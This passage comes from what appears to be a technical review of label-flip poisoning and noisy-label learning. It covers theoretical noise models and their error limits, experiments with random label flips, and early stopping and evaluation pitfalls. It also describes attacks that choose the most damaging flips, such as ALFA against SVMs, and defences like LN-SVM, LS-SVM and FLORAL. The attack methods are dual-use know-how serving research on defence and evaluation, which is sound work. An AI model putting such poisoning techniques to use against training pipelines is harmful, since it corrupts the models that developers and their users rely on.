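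In the same paper, Toner and Storkey report a clear case in which choosing a model by its noisy accuracy failed. They trained decision trees, which classify an input by applying a series of tests to it, on data in which 42% of labels had been changed to one particular other class. The tree depth with the best noisy accuracy had a clean accuracy 18% below the best available. A neural network trained on the same data reached its noisy and clean peaks at almost the same epoch. Toner and Storkey acknowledge that their theory does not explain why networks do so well.

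Chen and colleagues tested the idea on Clothing1M, a dataset of a million clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors. With standard training, the model chosen using 14,000 clean validation images had 68.99% accuracy on a clean test set, compared with 69.12% for the model chosen using 14,000 noisy ones. The test set has 10,000 images, so this difference is well within sampling error.

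The size of the validation set also matters. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with 1,000 noisy validation cases, a model chosen in advance has at most a 1% chance of scoring more than 4.8 points above its expected noisy accuracy. To get the same assurance for all of 100 epochs at once, the standard correction raises the margin to 6.8 points.

These results concern held-out labels. Accuracy on the noisy training labels can be a poor guide to clean accuracy, even when the noise is random. Chen and colleagues give an example with eight possible inputs and a 25% chance of mislabelling. With one training example per input, a classifier can match every training label, including the wrong ones, and its clean accuracy is then 75%. With 32 examples, the correct label is the most common one at every input, so the best classifier matches only 75% of the training labels but has 100% clean accuracy.

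Adversarial flips can violate every condition above. In the horror-film attack, the chance of a wrong label depends on the input and not just on its class. The most common label for a horror review is also the wrong one, so the noise isn't class-preserving. When Toner and Storkey increased random noise, the noisy and clean stopping rules diverged as soon as the noise stopped being class-preserving.

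An attacker can mislead a developer without going that far. If the attacker flips 40% of the labels in one half of the data, correct labels are still the majority everywhere, but an error in that half lowers noisy accuracy only a fifth as much as an error elsewhere. A model with 80% clean accuracy whose errors all fall in the attacked half would score 76% on the noisy labels, while a model with 95% clean accuracy whose errors all fall in the other half would score 75%. Noisy validation sets have given good results when the label errors were random or naturally occurring, which is weak evidence about an attacker who chooses which labels to flip.

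### The convention in learning theory

Training on corrupted examples and measuring error against the truth goes back at least to the 1980s. In 1984 Leslie Valiant defined "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. A PAC learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a rule with error below ε, whatever the true rule and the distribution of inputs. Valiant assumed that the training labels were correct. Later theorists kept the same goal but allowed errors in the labels, or in both the inputs and the labels.

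Angluin and Laird illustrate this with a customs official learning to recognise smugglers from search results. A search sometimes misses hidden goods, or finds contraband that someone else put in an innocent traveller's bag. Each search gives the wrong result with the same probability η, below one half, and the errors don't change the travellers themselves. The official must learn to recognise actual smugglers, including those the searches would miss.

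Their method picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest noisy labels. A rule with true error *d* disagrees with them at an expected rate of η + *d*(1 − 2η), so every rule with error above ε is expected to disagree more often than the true rule, by at least *s* = ε(1 − 2η). By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far averages stray from their expected values, (2/*s*²) ln(2*N*/δ) examples are enough to detect this difference among *N* candidate rules. For 1,000 rules and ε = δ = 5%, that is about 23,500 examples at 20% noise and 212,000 at 40%. Without noise, about 200 would be enough.

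Angluin and Laird also note that their model does not apply when noise changes the inputs as well as the labels, such as through errors on a transmission line. The examples then come from a different distribution from the true one, and error measured on that distribution may not be the error of interest.

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, study an adversary that Valiant introduced in 1985. The adversary gains control of each training example with probability η and may replace both its input and its label with anything. It knows the true rule and has unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li define the learner's error on the true distributions and stress that they do not ask the learner to "fit the noise".

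Except for the simplest families of rules, no method can guarantee error below ε unless η, the fraction of training examples that are malicious, is less than ε/(1 + ε). For 90% accuracy, fewer than about 9% of the examples may be malicious. The proof considers two possible true rules that differ on cases with total probability ε. At η = ε/(1 + ε), the adversary can add just enough false examples to make the training data look the same under both rules, so neither more data nor a better algorithm helps.

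Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, give the adversary more power. It sees the whole training sample, then picks which examples to remove and replaces them with any others. The number it may replace is random, averaging η times the sample size. In the conference version, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999) show that a reasonable number of examples is enough to reach any error above 2η, provided the family of rules isn't infinitely flexible.

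According to *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026), a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input cannot, in general, achieve error below 2η. Blanc adds that the same limit applies when the adversary may change only labels, a model called nasty classification noise. Of these models, it is the closest to label poisoning as defined at the start, though that definition sets the budget as a fixed number of flips.

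| Noise model | Who selects the examples to corrupt | What can change | Limit for classifiers with fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification noise (Angluin and Laird) | Chance | Labels | Any error is reachable if η is below 1/2 |
| Malicious noise (Kearns and Li) | Chance | Inputs and labels | No guarantee below η/(1 − η) |
| Nasty noise (Bshouty and colleagues) | The adversary, after seeing the sample | Inputs and labels | No guarantee below 2η |
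| Nasty classification noise (Bshouty and colleagues) | The adversary, after seeing the sample | Labels | No guarantee below 2η |

At η = 5%, the malicious adversary can force an error of about 5.3%, and the nasty adversary can force 10% by changing labels alone. In these worst cases, choosing which examples to corrupt helps an attacker more than being able to rewrite inputs.

Blanc's account of the 2η limit shows why the choice of test labels matters. If spammers post one review word for word so often that it makes up 10% of all reviews, an attacker can flip half of its labels, or 5% of the training set. That text then appears in the training set as positive half the time and negative half the time, whichever label was correct. A classifier that always labels it positive when the correct label is negative has an error of 10% against the clean labels, twice the share of flipped labels, but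 only 5% against the corrupted ones. Blanc notes that the literature uses both measures. Against the corrupted labels, minimising disagreements already gives the best possible error of about η, and the harder problem of recovering the original rule is not tested.

In this example, a classifier that tosses a coin each time it sees the repeated review does better, with an expected error of 5% whichever label is correct. Blanc proves that, with suitable random answers, a learner can get arbitrarily close to an error of η under nasty classification noise. Random answers also lower the limit for malicious noise to half of η/(1 − η), and the limit for nasty noise to 1.5η when the learner doesn't know the distribution of inputs. If no single input is common, the classifier can toss all its coins in advance and then give fixed answers with nearly the same error.

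These limits allow for the worst-case data distribution and a perfect adversary, so they don't predict accuracy on a particular dataset. At a 25% poisoning rate, 2η is 50%, no better than guessing, but the language model that Bal and colleagues poisoned at that rate still classified 86.1% of film reviews correctly. In practice, film reviews rarely repeat word for word, and attackers use heuristics.

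### The two worst cases as formulas

For a given training set and training method, the worst case over label flips can be written down directly. Let *f*_ỹ be the model that the method produces when the training labels are ỹ. With a budget of *k* flips,

worst error after poisoning = max over ỹ of P(*f*_ỹ(*x*) ≠ *y*),

where ỹ ranges over all labellings that differ from the correct one in at most *k* places. For feature perturbations of a trained model *f*, with Δ again the set of permitted changes,

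worst error under perturbation = average over (*x*, *y*) of [max over δ in Δ of 1{*f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y*}],

where 1{…} is 1 if the model errs and 0 if it doesn't. Both formulas draw (*x*, *y*) from the clean distribution and use the correct label *y*.

In the first formula, the maximum is outside the probability, so the attacker chooses one set of flips and the developer trains one model, which is tested on every case. In the second, the maximum is inside the average, so the attacker chooses again for each test case while the model stays the same.

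The position of the maximum also determines how much computation the search needs. Trying each label flip on its own in a training set of 10,000 labels takes 10,000 training runs, and trying pairs of flips takes additional runs. Trying 100 changes to each of 2,000 test reviews takes 200,000 predictions and no training.

Moving the maximum inside the average in the first formula allows a different set of flips for each test case. Rosenfeld and colleagues' certified accuracy is based on this rule, which is more generous to the attacker. Suppose the budget is one flip, one possible flip makes the model misclassify only review A, and another makes it misclassify only review B. A real attacker can cause only one of these errors, but the modified formula counts both.

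An attacker who controls both stages combines the two formulas:

max over ỹ of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [max over δ in Δ of 1{*f*_ỹ(*x* + δ) ≠ *y*}].

This is the worst case for the fourth cell of the grid, where training labels are poisoned and test inputs are perturbed. Setting *k* to zero reduces it to the perturbation formula for a model trained on correct labels, and allowing only δ = 0 reduces it to the poisoning formula.

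## Experiments with randomly flipped training labels

Because searching for the most damaging set of label flips is so expensive, many experiments flip labels at random instead, which estimates the average harm from a given number of flips rather than the maximum. The usual design has five steps:

1. Set aside a test set with correct labels.
2. Choose a flip rate, such as 20%, and change that share of the training labels by a random rule.
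3. Train the model on the changed labels.
4. Score it on the test set.
5. Repeat at other rates, including 0% for the baseline, and with several random seeds at each rate.

A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, so a new seed changes which labels are flipped and usually also the model's initial weights.

### The flipping rule

Readers need to know the rule for flipping labels to interpret a flip rate. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) compare four rules in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*. The first replaces each selected label with a random wrong class, so a 40% rate makes 40% of the labels wrong. The second picks each replacement at random from all the classes, including the correct one. With ten classes, about a tenth of the replacements are correct, so a 40% rate makes only about 36% of the labels wrong.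 The third shuffles the selected labels among themselves, which also leaves some of them correct. The fourth, called pair-flip, changes every selected label to the next class, so all the selected 3s become 4s.

Bai, Yang and colleagues point out in *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* that some published flip rates count a label as flipped even when the random draw returns the correct label, and others don't. They use both conventions in the paper.

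At high flip rates, the result depends on whether replacement labels are drawn from only the wrong classes or from all classes. With ten classes and a 90% rate, drawing from only the wrong classes makes every label equally common for every kind of image, so the labels carry no information. Drawing from all classes leaves 19% of the labels correct and gives each wrong class 9%. Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues use the second rule in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, and their tables list 42.7% accuracy for a standard network on CIFAR-10 at a 90% rate.

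At a 100% flip rate, drawing replacement labels from all classes makes the labels purely random. When the labels were drawn only from wrong classes, Baygorrea and Gomes's network scored 0.5% on MNIST digits, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because it had learned which class each image did not belong to.

Accuracy also depends on how the wrong labels are spread across classes. Bai and colleagues trained a standard network on CIFAR-10 and got 75.5% accuracy with 50% of labels flipped to random classes, but only 63.3% with 45% pair-flipped, where all of a class's wrong labels go to one other class. With pair-flips, that other class receives 45% of the labels, close to the 55% that stay correct, whereas with random flips each wrong class receives only about 5.6%, far fewer than the 50% that stay correct. The standard deviation over five runs was 1.2 points for random flips and 6.0 for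 pair-flips, so a single pair-flip run is an unreliable estimate of accuracy.

All four rules ignore the content of the image, although people mislabel some images more easily than others. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) includes a rule that depends on the image. A network is first trained on clean data, and the rule then favours the wrong classes to which this network gives higher probability for each image. The algorithm as written in the paper trains that network on the test set. The training labels then depend on the test data, so the condition for an unbiased score no longer strictly holds, though the effect may be small.

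### Fitting wrong labels and predicting correct ones

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. A small version of Inception, an image-classification network, matched all of the random labels in training, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the same as guessing. When trained on the correct labels with the same settings, it also matched all of them, and its test accuracy was 85.75%. On ImageNet, a larger version matched 95.20% of more than a million random training labels, drawn from 1,000 classes, and its test accuracy was 0.11%.

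Networks of this size have ample capacity to memorise their training labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* adjustable weights can reproduce any labelling of *n* examples with *d* input numbers each. That is 102,352 weights for their cropped CIFAR-10 images, while the small Inception network has about 1.65 million. In the experiments, ordinary training also finds suitable weights, which the proof does not guarantee.

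Six months later, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues reported high test accuracy after training on mostly wrong labels (*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, 2017). They kept every correctly labelled example and added randomly labelled ones. On MNIST, a convolutional network scored 91% with 100 random labels for every correct one. On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer network scored 85% at a ratio of 10 to 1. On ImageNet, a network reached 70% top-5 accuracy at 5 to 1, where an answer counts as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest-ranked classes.

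Some random labels are correct by chance, so with 100 random labels for every clean one on MNIST, about 11 of every 101 labels are correct. That is 10.9%, compared with 9.9% for each wrong class, and the one-point difference was enough for the network to learn. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the wrong labels push the network in many directions and roughly cancel out, while the slightly more common correct labels add up. Consistent with this, the network was more robust to noise when each training step averaged over more examples.

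Adding wrong labels does less harm than replacing correct ones. About 18% of labels were correct in Rolnick and colleagues' CIFAR-10 data at a noise ratio of 10 to 1, and 19% were correct in the CIFAR-10 result from Liu and colleagues' tables, yet accuracy was 85% in the first case and 42.7% in the second. Different networks may explain part of the gap, but flipping labels in a fixed training set also destroys most of the correct ones, while Rolnick and colleagues kept them all. Their network needed more correct labels as the noise grew. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed 2,000 at 10 to 1 and 10,000 at 50 to 1.

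In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove that certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the training set grows, as long as the share of labels flipped evenly across classes is below (*K* − 1)/*K*, which is 90% for ten classes. The theorem does not give the amount of data needed at a given noise rate.

Zhang and colleagues' main result is about accuracy on the training labels, and Rolnick and colleagues' is about accuracy on a clean-labelled test set. A network can do well on both. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, their networks still matched every training label, but test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. A network that matches every training label when 20% of them are wrong misclassifies exactly 20% of its training images. Its accuracy on new images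 depends on how much each memorised error affects its predictions for similar images.

In Rolnick and colleagues' main experiments, the network could not memorise every training label, because the same images appeared with different random labels and the network gives only one answer per image. As a check, they repeated the experiment on a small part of MNIST with a different image for each noisy label, and accuracy was essentially the same.

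### Early learning and memorisation

Networks usually learn the general pattern before they memorise the wrong labels. Liu and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random and tracked the mislabelled training images separately. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of these images, but later it switched to the wrong labels.

During training, each example pushes the model towards its label, in proportion to the gap between the predicted probability and that label. Suppose that, of 100 similar positive reviews, 80 have the correct label and 20 the wrong one. At first the model gives each class a probability of 50%, so every review pushes with a strength of 0.5. The correct labels push with a total strength of 40 and the wrong ones with 10, so the model moves towards predicting "positive". Once it gives "positive" a probability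 of 95%, each correct label pushes with a strength of only 0.05 and each wrong one with 0.95. The totals are now 4 and 19, so the wrong labels dominate.

The model can then memorise the wrong labels if it is flexible enough to fit those 20 reviews separately from the rest. Liu and colleagues prove that both phases occur in a linear classifier with two classes and almost as many input features as training examples. They describe the step from linear to nonlinear models as an open problem.

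Baygorrea and Gomes measure this process by the memorised fraction, the share of mislabelled training examples for which the model outputs the wrong label assigned to them. Some matches happen by luck, especially early in training when predictions are poor, so they also calculate a chance level.

Memorising random label errors doesn't help a model on new data, even when the new labels are noisy too. In 89 runs on MNIST, Baygorrea and Gomes measured how much a model's predictions revealed about the label errors. On the training images, this measure rose as the model memorised more, but it stayed near zero on held-out images with newly drawn errors. By contrast, the errors in the previous section's relabelled horror-film reviews followed a pattern that also held for new reviews.

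### "Best" and "last" scores

Because test accuracy can peak and then fall during training, many papers on label noise report both the "best" score, which is the highest test accuracy at any epoch, and the "last" score, which is the test accuracy when training ends. A large gap between them suggests that the model went on to memorise wrong labels, but doesn't prove it, because accuracy can also fall when the labels are correct. One of Zhang and colleagues' networks, trained on ImageNet with correct labels, peaked at 72.57% and finished at 67.18%.

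Both scores need a clean-labelled test set, but only the best score uses it to choose the model. A developer without clean labels cannot choose this way, and doing so inflates the score. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 85% at each of 100 epochs. With 2,000 test cases, each score has a standard error of 0.8 points, and if the errors were independent, the highest of the 100 scores would average about 87%. Errors at nearby epochs tend to be correlated, so the inflation is usually smaller. Zhang and colleagues note that a rigorous claim about early stopping would need a second test set that was not used to choose the epoch.

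Comparing one method's best score with another's validated score can reverse a ranking. Liu and colleagues chose the settings for their method, ELR+, on separate validation data, but took the results for a rival method, DivideMix, from a paper that reported best scores. On CIFAR-10 at an 80% flip rate, ELR+ scored 91.1% and DivideMix 93.2%. Liu and colleagues also reported a best score of 93.3% for ELR+, which turns its 2.1-point deficit into a 0.1-point lead, too small to show that either method is better. At a 90% flip rate, the best score for ELR+ was 3.5 points above its validated score.

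The last score avoids this selection, but it depends on the chosen training length. A method that scores poorly after 300 epochs might have scored well after 50. Ma and colleagues therefore report a third score alongside best and last, from a model selected on noisy validation data.

### Choosing the epoch with clean or noisy validation labels

Toner and Storkey, whose comparison of noisy and clean early stopping appears in the previous section, also trained networks for a fixed number of epochs without early stopping. The table gives accuracy on clean test labels for networks trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss function.

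| Dataset and noise | Noisy validation | Clean validation | No early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random flips | 88.4% | 88.3% | 34.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random flips | 83.2% | 83.0% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-10, random flips | 59.5% | 63.7% | 37.2% |
| CIFAR-100, random flips | 51.9% | 51.3% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, class-dependent flips | 83.6% | 83.6% | 84.5% |

In the first four rows, stopping early made a much larger difference than using clean validation labels. The only sizeable advantage for clean labels is the 4.2-point gap on CIFAR-10, where the noisy-validation result has a standard deviation of 2.5 points over three runs.

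Early stopping didn't always help. Across all of Toner and Storkey's datasets and loss functions, early stopping based on noisy validation labels beat the fixed schedule in 75% of cases. But with class-dependent flips on CIFAR-10 and a loss function corrected for the known flip rates, the fixed schedule reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for early stopping on noisy validation labels and 85.4% on clean ones, because both stopping rules ended training too soon. Toner and Storkey warn that when only about 5% of labels are wrong, accuracy can fall after its first peak and later climb to a higher one, which a stopping rule with low patience would miss.

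Recent benchmarks more closely reflect the data a developer would have. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) tunes its models on noisy validation data because developers would have to label a clean set by hand. *crowd-hpo* (2025) studies labels from crowds of error-prone annotators. In its experiments, tuning on clean validation data brought large gains over default settings and changed the ranking of methods, so that ranking may not hold for developers who have no clean labels. Selection rules designed for noisy validation labels also improved strongly on the defaults.

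A stopping rule that needs no validation labels would leave more data for training. Baygorrea and Gomes tested one based only on the shape of the model's predicted probabilities. It roughly matched established rules when up to 40% of training labels were flipped, but lost much more accuracy than they did at 60% and above.

### A small experiment in detail

Khan and Abusaqer applied the basic protocol to MNIST and to Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, using 8,000 training and 2,000 test images from each. They tested two linear models, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separate classes using weighted sums of pixel values. They also tested a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 decision trees.

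| Dataset and model | No flips | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 87.65% | 85.90% | 83.00% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00% | 81.25% | 80.45% | 79.05% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 94.20% | 94.40% | 94.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 81.05% | 79.75% | 77.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65% | 71.50% | 70.05% | 70.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 83.85% | 83.95% | 84.35% |

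With 20% of MNIST training labels flipped, logistic regression classified 141 fewer of the 2,000 test images correctly, a drop of 7.05 percentage points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 points, so the drop is far larger than test-set sampling would produce. Accuracy also fell steadily as the share of flipped labels rose from 5% to 20%, which supports a real effect.

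The random forest's score fell by 0.75 points under the same conditions, a difference of 15 images. Each of its MNIST scores has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the difference would have a standard error of 0.7 points if the scores were independent. The true standard error is probably smaller, because both scores come from the same images. The result is compatible with no loss or with a loss of a point or two.

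In three rows, accuracy rises at some point as more labels are flipped. On MNIST, the random forest classified four more images correctly with 10% of labels flipped than with 5%. On Fashion-MNIST, its accuracy rose from 83.85% at 5% to 84.35% at 20%, and the linear SVM classified 12 more images correctly at 20% than at 10%. Khan and Abusaqer say that SVM did worst at 10%, but each of its scores has a standard error of about 1 point. The data don't show that 10% is worse than 20% for the SVM, or that extra wrong labels help the forest.

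Khan and Abusaqer used one fixed seed, so we also can't tell how much their results depend on which labels were flipped. The linear SVM on Fashion-MNIST lost 5.15 points at the 5% rate and less than 1 further point by 20%. That could be how this model responds to noise, or it could be an unlucky draw at 5%. Running five or ten seeds at each rate would help show which.

The comparison between models is better supported. At the 20% rate, both linear models lost about 5 to 7 points on each dataset, while the random forest lost less than 1. One plausible reason is that scattered errors mislead different trees in different ways, so the wrong votes are outvoted. Khan and Abusaqer caution that the result applies to simple random corruption and doesn't show that random forests are robust to poisoning in general.

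### Random flips and an attacker's choice

Rolnick and colleagues assume that the wrong labels arise by chance rather than from an adversary. Their results, like Khan and Abusaqer's, depend on errors being spread widely enough that correct labels outnumber them wherever they occur, but an attacker can concentrate the same number of flips in one place.

Khan and Abusaqer's MNIST training set has about 800 images of each digit, and a 10% rate allows 800 flips. Random selection changes about 80 of the 7s and leaves 720 correct. An attacker could instead use nearly all the flips to relabel every 7 as a 1. A model trained on those labels would classify most new 7s as 1s and lose roughly 10 points of accuracy, whereas the random forest lost 0.35 points to random flips at the same rate. Running more seeds would make the estimate of the average loss more precise, but would almost certainly never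 produce a set of flips like this one.

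## Experiments with training labels flipped by an adversary

On most datasets, the most harmful label flips are less obvious than relabelling every 7 as a 1, so an attacker needs an algorithm to search for them. Much of the early work on such algorithms used support vector machines (SVMs), which researchers could retrain quickly on a few hundred examples.

An SVM gives each input *x* a score *f*(*x*) and predicts the positive class if the score is above zero. With labels *y* written as +1 and −1, training minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − *y* × *f*(*x*)), summed over the training set, plus a penalty that favours simple boundaries. An example well on the correct side of the boundary adds no loss. A linear SVM has a straight boundary, while an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which compares inputs by their distance, can have a curved one.

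Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, used a heuristic to choose which training labels to flip and proposed a defence that later papers call LN-SVM. The SVM's training objective uses labels only in pairs, as products *y*ᵢ*y*ⱼ. LN-SVM assumes that each label flips independently with the same probability μ, which multiplies the expected product for two different examples by (1 − 2μ)². It trains on these expected products, so at μ = 25% the product for each pair of different examples counts a quarter as much. An attacker who chooses flips for their combined effect violates the independence assumption.

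### The two-level problem

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, wrote the attacker's task as two nested problems. The attacker picks at most *k* labels to flip, which gives the training labels ỹ, and wants to

maximise the total loss of *f*_ỹ on the correctly labelled test cases,

where *f*_ỹ is the classifier that minimises

γ × (total loss on the training set with labels ỹ) + ‖*f*‖².

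Here ‖*f*‖² is the penalty for complicated boundaries, and γ sets the weight of the training loss relative to this penalty. This is the worst-case formula for label poisoning from the theory section, with loss in place of error. The general version can count some flips more than others toward the adversary's limit, but the experiments count all flips equally.

Picking flips one at a time against the current classifier works badly, because each flip can move the decision boundary and change which other flips are useful. Trying every combination takes too long. Xiao and colleagues tried this to find the best 20 flips among 300 examples, which meant checking more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations, and gave up after a month on a 12-core workstation.

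Their approximate method, ALFA, looks for flipped labels that the original classifier fits badly and the retrained classifier fits well. Suppose the original classifier gives a positive example a score of +2, so that flipping its label produces a hinge loss of 3. If the other flips move the boundary so that the example's score becomes −0.5, the loss on the flipped label falls to 0.5, and the retrained classifier now predicts that label. ALFA alternates between training an SVM on the current flips and choosing new flips for that SVM. It usually converged within 5 to 10 rounds and took about three seconds on 300 examples. It measures loss on the original training set, so the test set stays independent of the attack.

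Xiao and colleagues compared ALFA with three simpler rules: flipping labels at random, flipping those nearest the boundary, and flipping those furthest from it. They generated two-dimensional points whose classes meet along a straight line or a parabola, trained on 100 points with 20 labels flipped, and tested on 800 correctly labelled points. The table converts their error rates to accuracy.

| True boundary and model | No flips | Random | Nearest | Furthest | ALFA |
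|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, linear SVM | 98.2% | 98.1% | 93.1% | 90.5% | 78.2% |
| Straight, RBF SVM | 96.8% | 96.0% | 96.5% | 73.5% | 67.6% |
| Parabola, linear SVM | 76.5% | 71.2% | 70.8% | 59.5% | 52.0% |
| Parabola, RBF SVM | 94.9% | 90.6% | 89.9% | 87.1% | 59.2% |

Flipping 20 labels with ALFA lowered accuracy by 20 to 36 points, while flipping 20 at random lowered it by 0.1 to 5.3 points. Xiao and colleagues say that random flips hardly changed the error rate, which is true for the straight boundary but not for the parabola, where accuracy fell by 4.3 and 5.3 points.

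They then repeated the comparison on ten real datasets, with 200 training examples, 800 test examples and 60 repetitions. On many of them, 20 ALFA flips (10% of the labels) were enough to make the RBF SVM no better than guessing. They also adapted ALFA to attack LN-SVM, a defence that worked against random flips, and found that adversarially chosen flips still badly reduced its accuracy.

ALFA is also a heuristic, and it does not always find the most harmful flips. With large budgets on some datasets, flipping the furthest examples pushed the error rate above 50%, while the error rate under ALFA stayed at about 50%. By the attacker's own formula, the higher error rate is the better result. Xiao and colleagues consider the lower one an advantage of ALFA, because a classifier that is wrong most of the time becomes useful again if someone reverses its answers, but a developer without clean labels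 wouldn't know to reverse them.

### Accuracy plotted against attack strength

Xiao and colleagues plotted error rate against the number of flipped labels. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2013) made testing at increasing attack strength part of a general procedure. When accuracy is plotted against the poisoning rate, the left end of the curve shows accuracy without poisoning, and the rest shows how quickly accuracy falls as the rate rises. A second curve for random flips shows how much more damage the attacker does by choosing which labels to flip.

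Testing a defence at only one poisoning rate can give the wrong impression of it. Bal and colleagues trained SVMs to tell handwritten 1s from 7s after poisoning the labels with alfa-tilt, a variant of ALFA from Xiao, Biggio and colleagues in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2015). The LS-SVM defence relabels training points whose labels disagree with those of their neighbours. The table shows accuracy at the end of training.

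| Labels flipped | Plain SVM | LS-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| 5% | 98.0% | 97.9% |
| 10% | 97.0% | 97.8% |
| 25% | 71.3% | 52.6% |

LS-SVM shows no loss when 10% of labels are flipped, but at 25% it does little better than guessing and is 19 points worse than having no defence. Testing only up to 10% would not have revealed this collapse. The table has no measurements between 10% and 25%, so we can't tell where the collapse begins.

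### How FLORAL trains

Bal and colleagues' defence, FLORAL, flips labels on purpose during training so that the classifier depends less on any small group of them. It is a form of adversarial training in which the simulated attacker alters labels instead of inputs.

FLORAL trains an RBF SVM, whose score for an input *x* is

*f*(*x*) = Σ λⱼ *y*ⱼ *K*(*x*, *x*ⱼ) + *b*.

Each training example *x*ⱼ votes for its own label *y*ⱼ. The vote counts for more if *x*ⱼ is close to *x*, as measured by *K*, and if *x*ⱼ has a large weight λⱼ. Training chooses the weights, which must lie between 0 and a fixed cap. Examples with a weight above zero are the support vectors, and they alone determine the boundary. Each round of FLORAL has four steps:

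1. Rank the training examples by weight and take the top 2*m*.
2. Flip the labels of *m* of these, chosen at random.
3. Take one gradient step on the weights, using the flipped labels.
4. Adjust the weights so that they satisfy the SVM's constraints again.

The gradient in step 3 for example *i* is *ỹ*ᵢ Σ λⱼ *ỹ*ⱼ *K*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) − 1. Ignoring the constant *b*, this is negative when the classifier gets the example wrong or only narrowly right, and the step then raises that example's weight. The step lowers the weight of an example that the classifier gets right by a wider margin.

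Step 4, the projection, finds the nearest weights that stay within the limits and give both classes the same total. Suppose ten positive examples have weights totalling 12 and ten negative ones have weights totalling 10, with none near the limits. The projection takes 0.1 from each positive weight and adds 0.1 to each negative one, so both totals become 11. The next round starts from these weights and picks new flips. Bal and colleagues ran 500 rounds on their small synthetic dataset and 1,000 on film reviews.

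The FLORAL paper considers a simpler design in which the simulated attacker maximises the training loss directly. It rejects this design partly because the attacker would flip the labels of the examples furthest from the boundary, changes that the paper regards as easy to spot. FLORAL's attacker instead targets the support vectors with the largest weights.

This choice also helps when the supplied labels are already poisoned. An example with a wrong label, surrounded by correctly labelled neighbours, is hard to fit, so its weight tends to grow. This often puts it in the top 2*m*, where FLORAL has an even chance of flipping it back. Bal and colleagues found that FLORAL restored 25 to 35% of the poisoned labels on the synthetic data, or about 31 to 44 labels if 125 of 500 were poisoned. This percentage excludes the correct labels that FLORAL flips.

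Bal and colleagues also prove that, with a small enough step size, the weights converge if they start close enough to an equilibrium between model and attacker. The proof assumes that the weights determine which labels are flipped, whereas in the experiments *m* out of 2*m* are chosen at random. Convergence also does not imply that the resulting classifier is accurate.

### Results on synthetic data

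The synthetic dataset, Moon, has 2,000 points in a plane, arranged in two interlocking crescents. Bal and colleagues used 500 for training. To poison the data, they trained a linear classifier on the correct labels and flipped the labels of the points furthest from its boundary, at rates from 5 to 25%. They repeated everything five times with different training and test splits.

The experiments compare FLORAL with a plain SVM, LN-SVM, LS-SVM and four other methods. Curie clusters the data and discards suspicious points. K-LID weights each point based on how the data lies around it. The last two are a small neural network and the same network with adversarial training on perturbed inputs. The table gives accuracy at a 10% poisoning rate, where "best" is the highest accuracy during training and "last" is the accuracy at the end.

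| Method | Correct labels, last | 10% flipped, best | 10% flipped, last | Change in last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORAL | 96.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% | −5.9 |
| Curie | 94.1% | 90.7% | 90.7% | −3.4 |
| K-LID | 96.6% | 90.8% | 90.7% | −5.9 |
| Plain SVM | 96.8% | 91.2% | 90.0% | −6.8 |
| LS-SVM | 88.1% | 89.4% | 89.4% | +1.3 |
| LN-SVM | 94.0% | 86.9% | 86.8% | −7.2 |
| Neural network | 96.0% | 85.9% | 85.5% | −10.5 |
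| Network trained on perturbed inputs | 96.4% | 92.7% | 85.3% | −11.1 |

The network trained on perturbed inputs ranks first on best accuracy, 0.3 points ahead of FLORAL. It ranks lowest on last accuracy, 5.4 points behind FLORAL, which ties for first with Curie and K-LID. Last accuracy is the more useful measure for a developer who has only poisoned labels. The table of averages doesn't report the spread over the five runs, so we can't tell whether gaps of a few tenths of a point are meaningful.

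Ranking by change in accuracy puts yet another method first. LS-SVM gained 1.3 points under attack while FLORAL lost 5.9, but FLORAL's final accuracy was still higher. A developer who expects 10% poisoning and has to choose one of these methods should compare their final accuracy.

LS-SVM's gain also depends on the RBF kernel parameter that controls how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. When Bal and colleagues halved this parameter, LS-SVM scored 95.2% with correct training labels and 87.4% after 10% poisoning, a loss of 7.8 points. A third setting gave 96.4% and 87.5%. The gain in the table therefore probably reflects an unusually poor baseline rather than resistance to poisoning.

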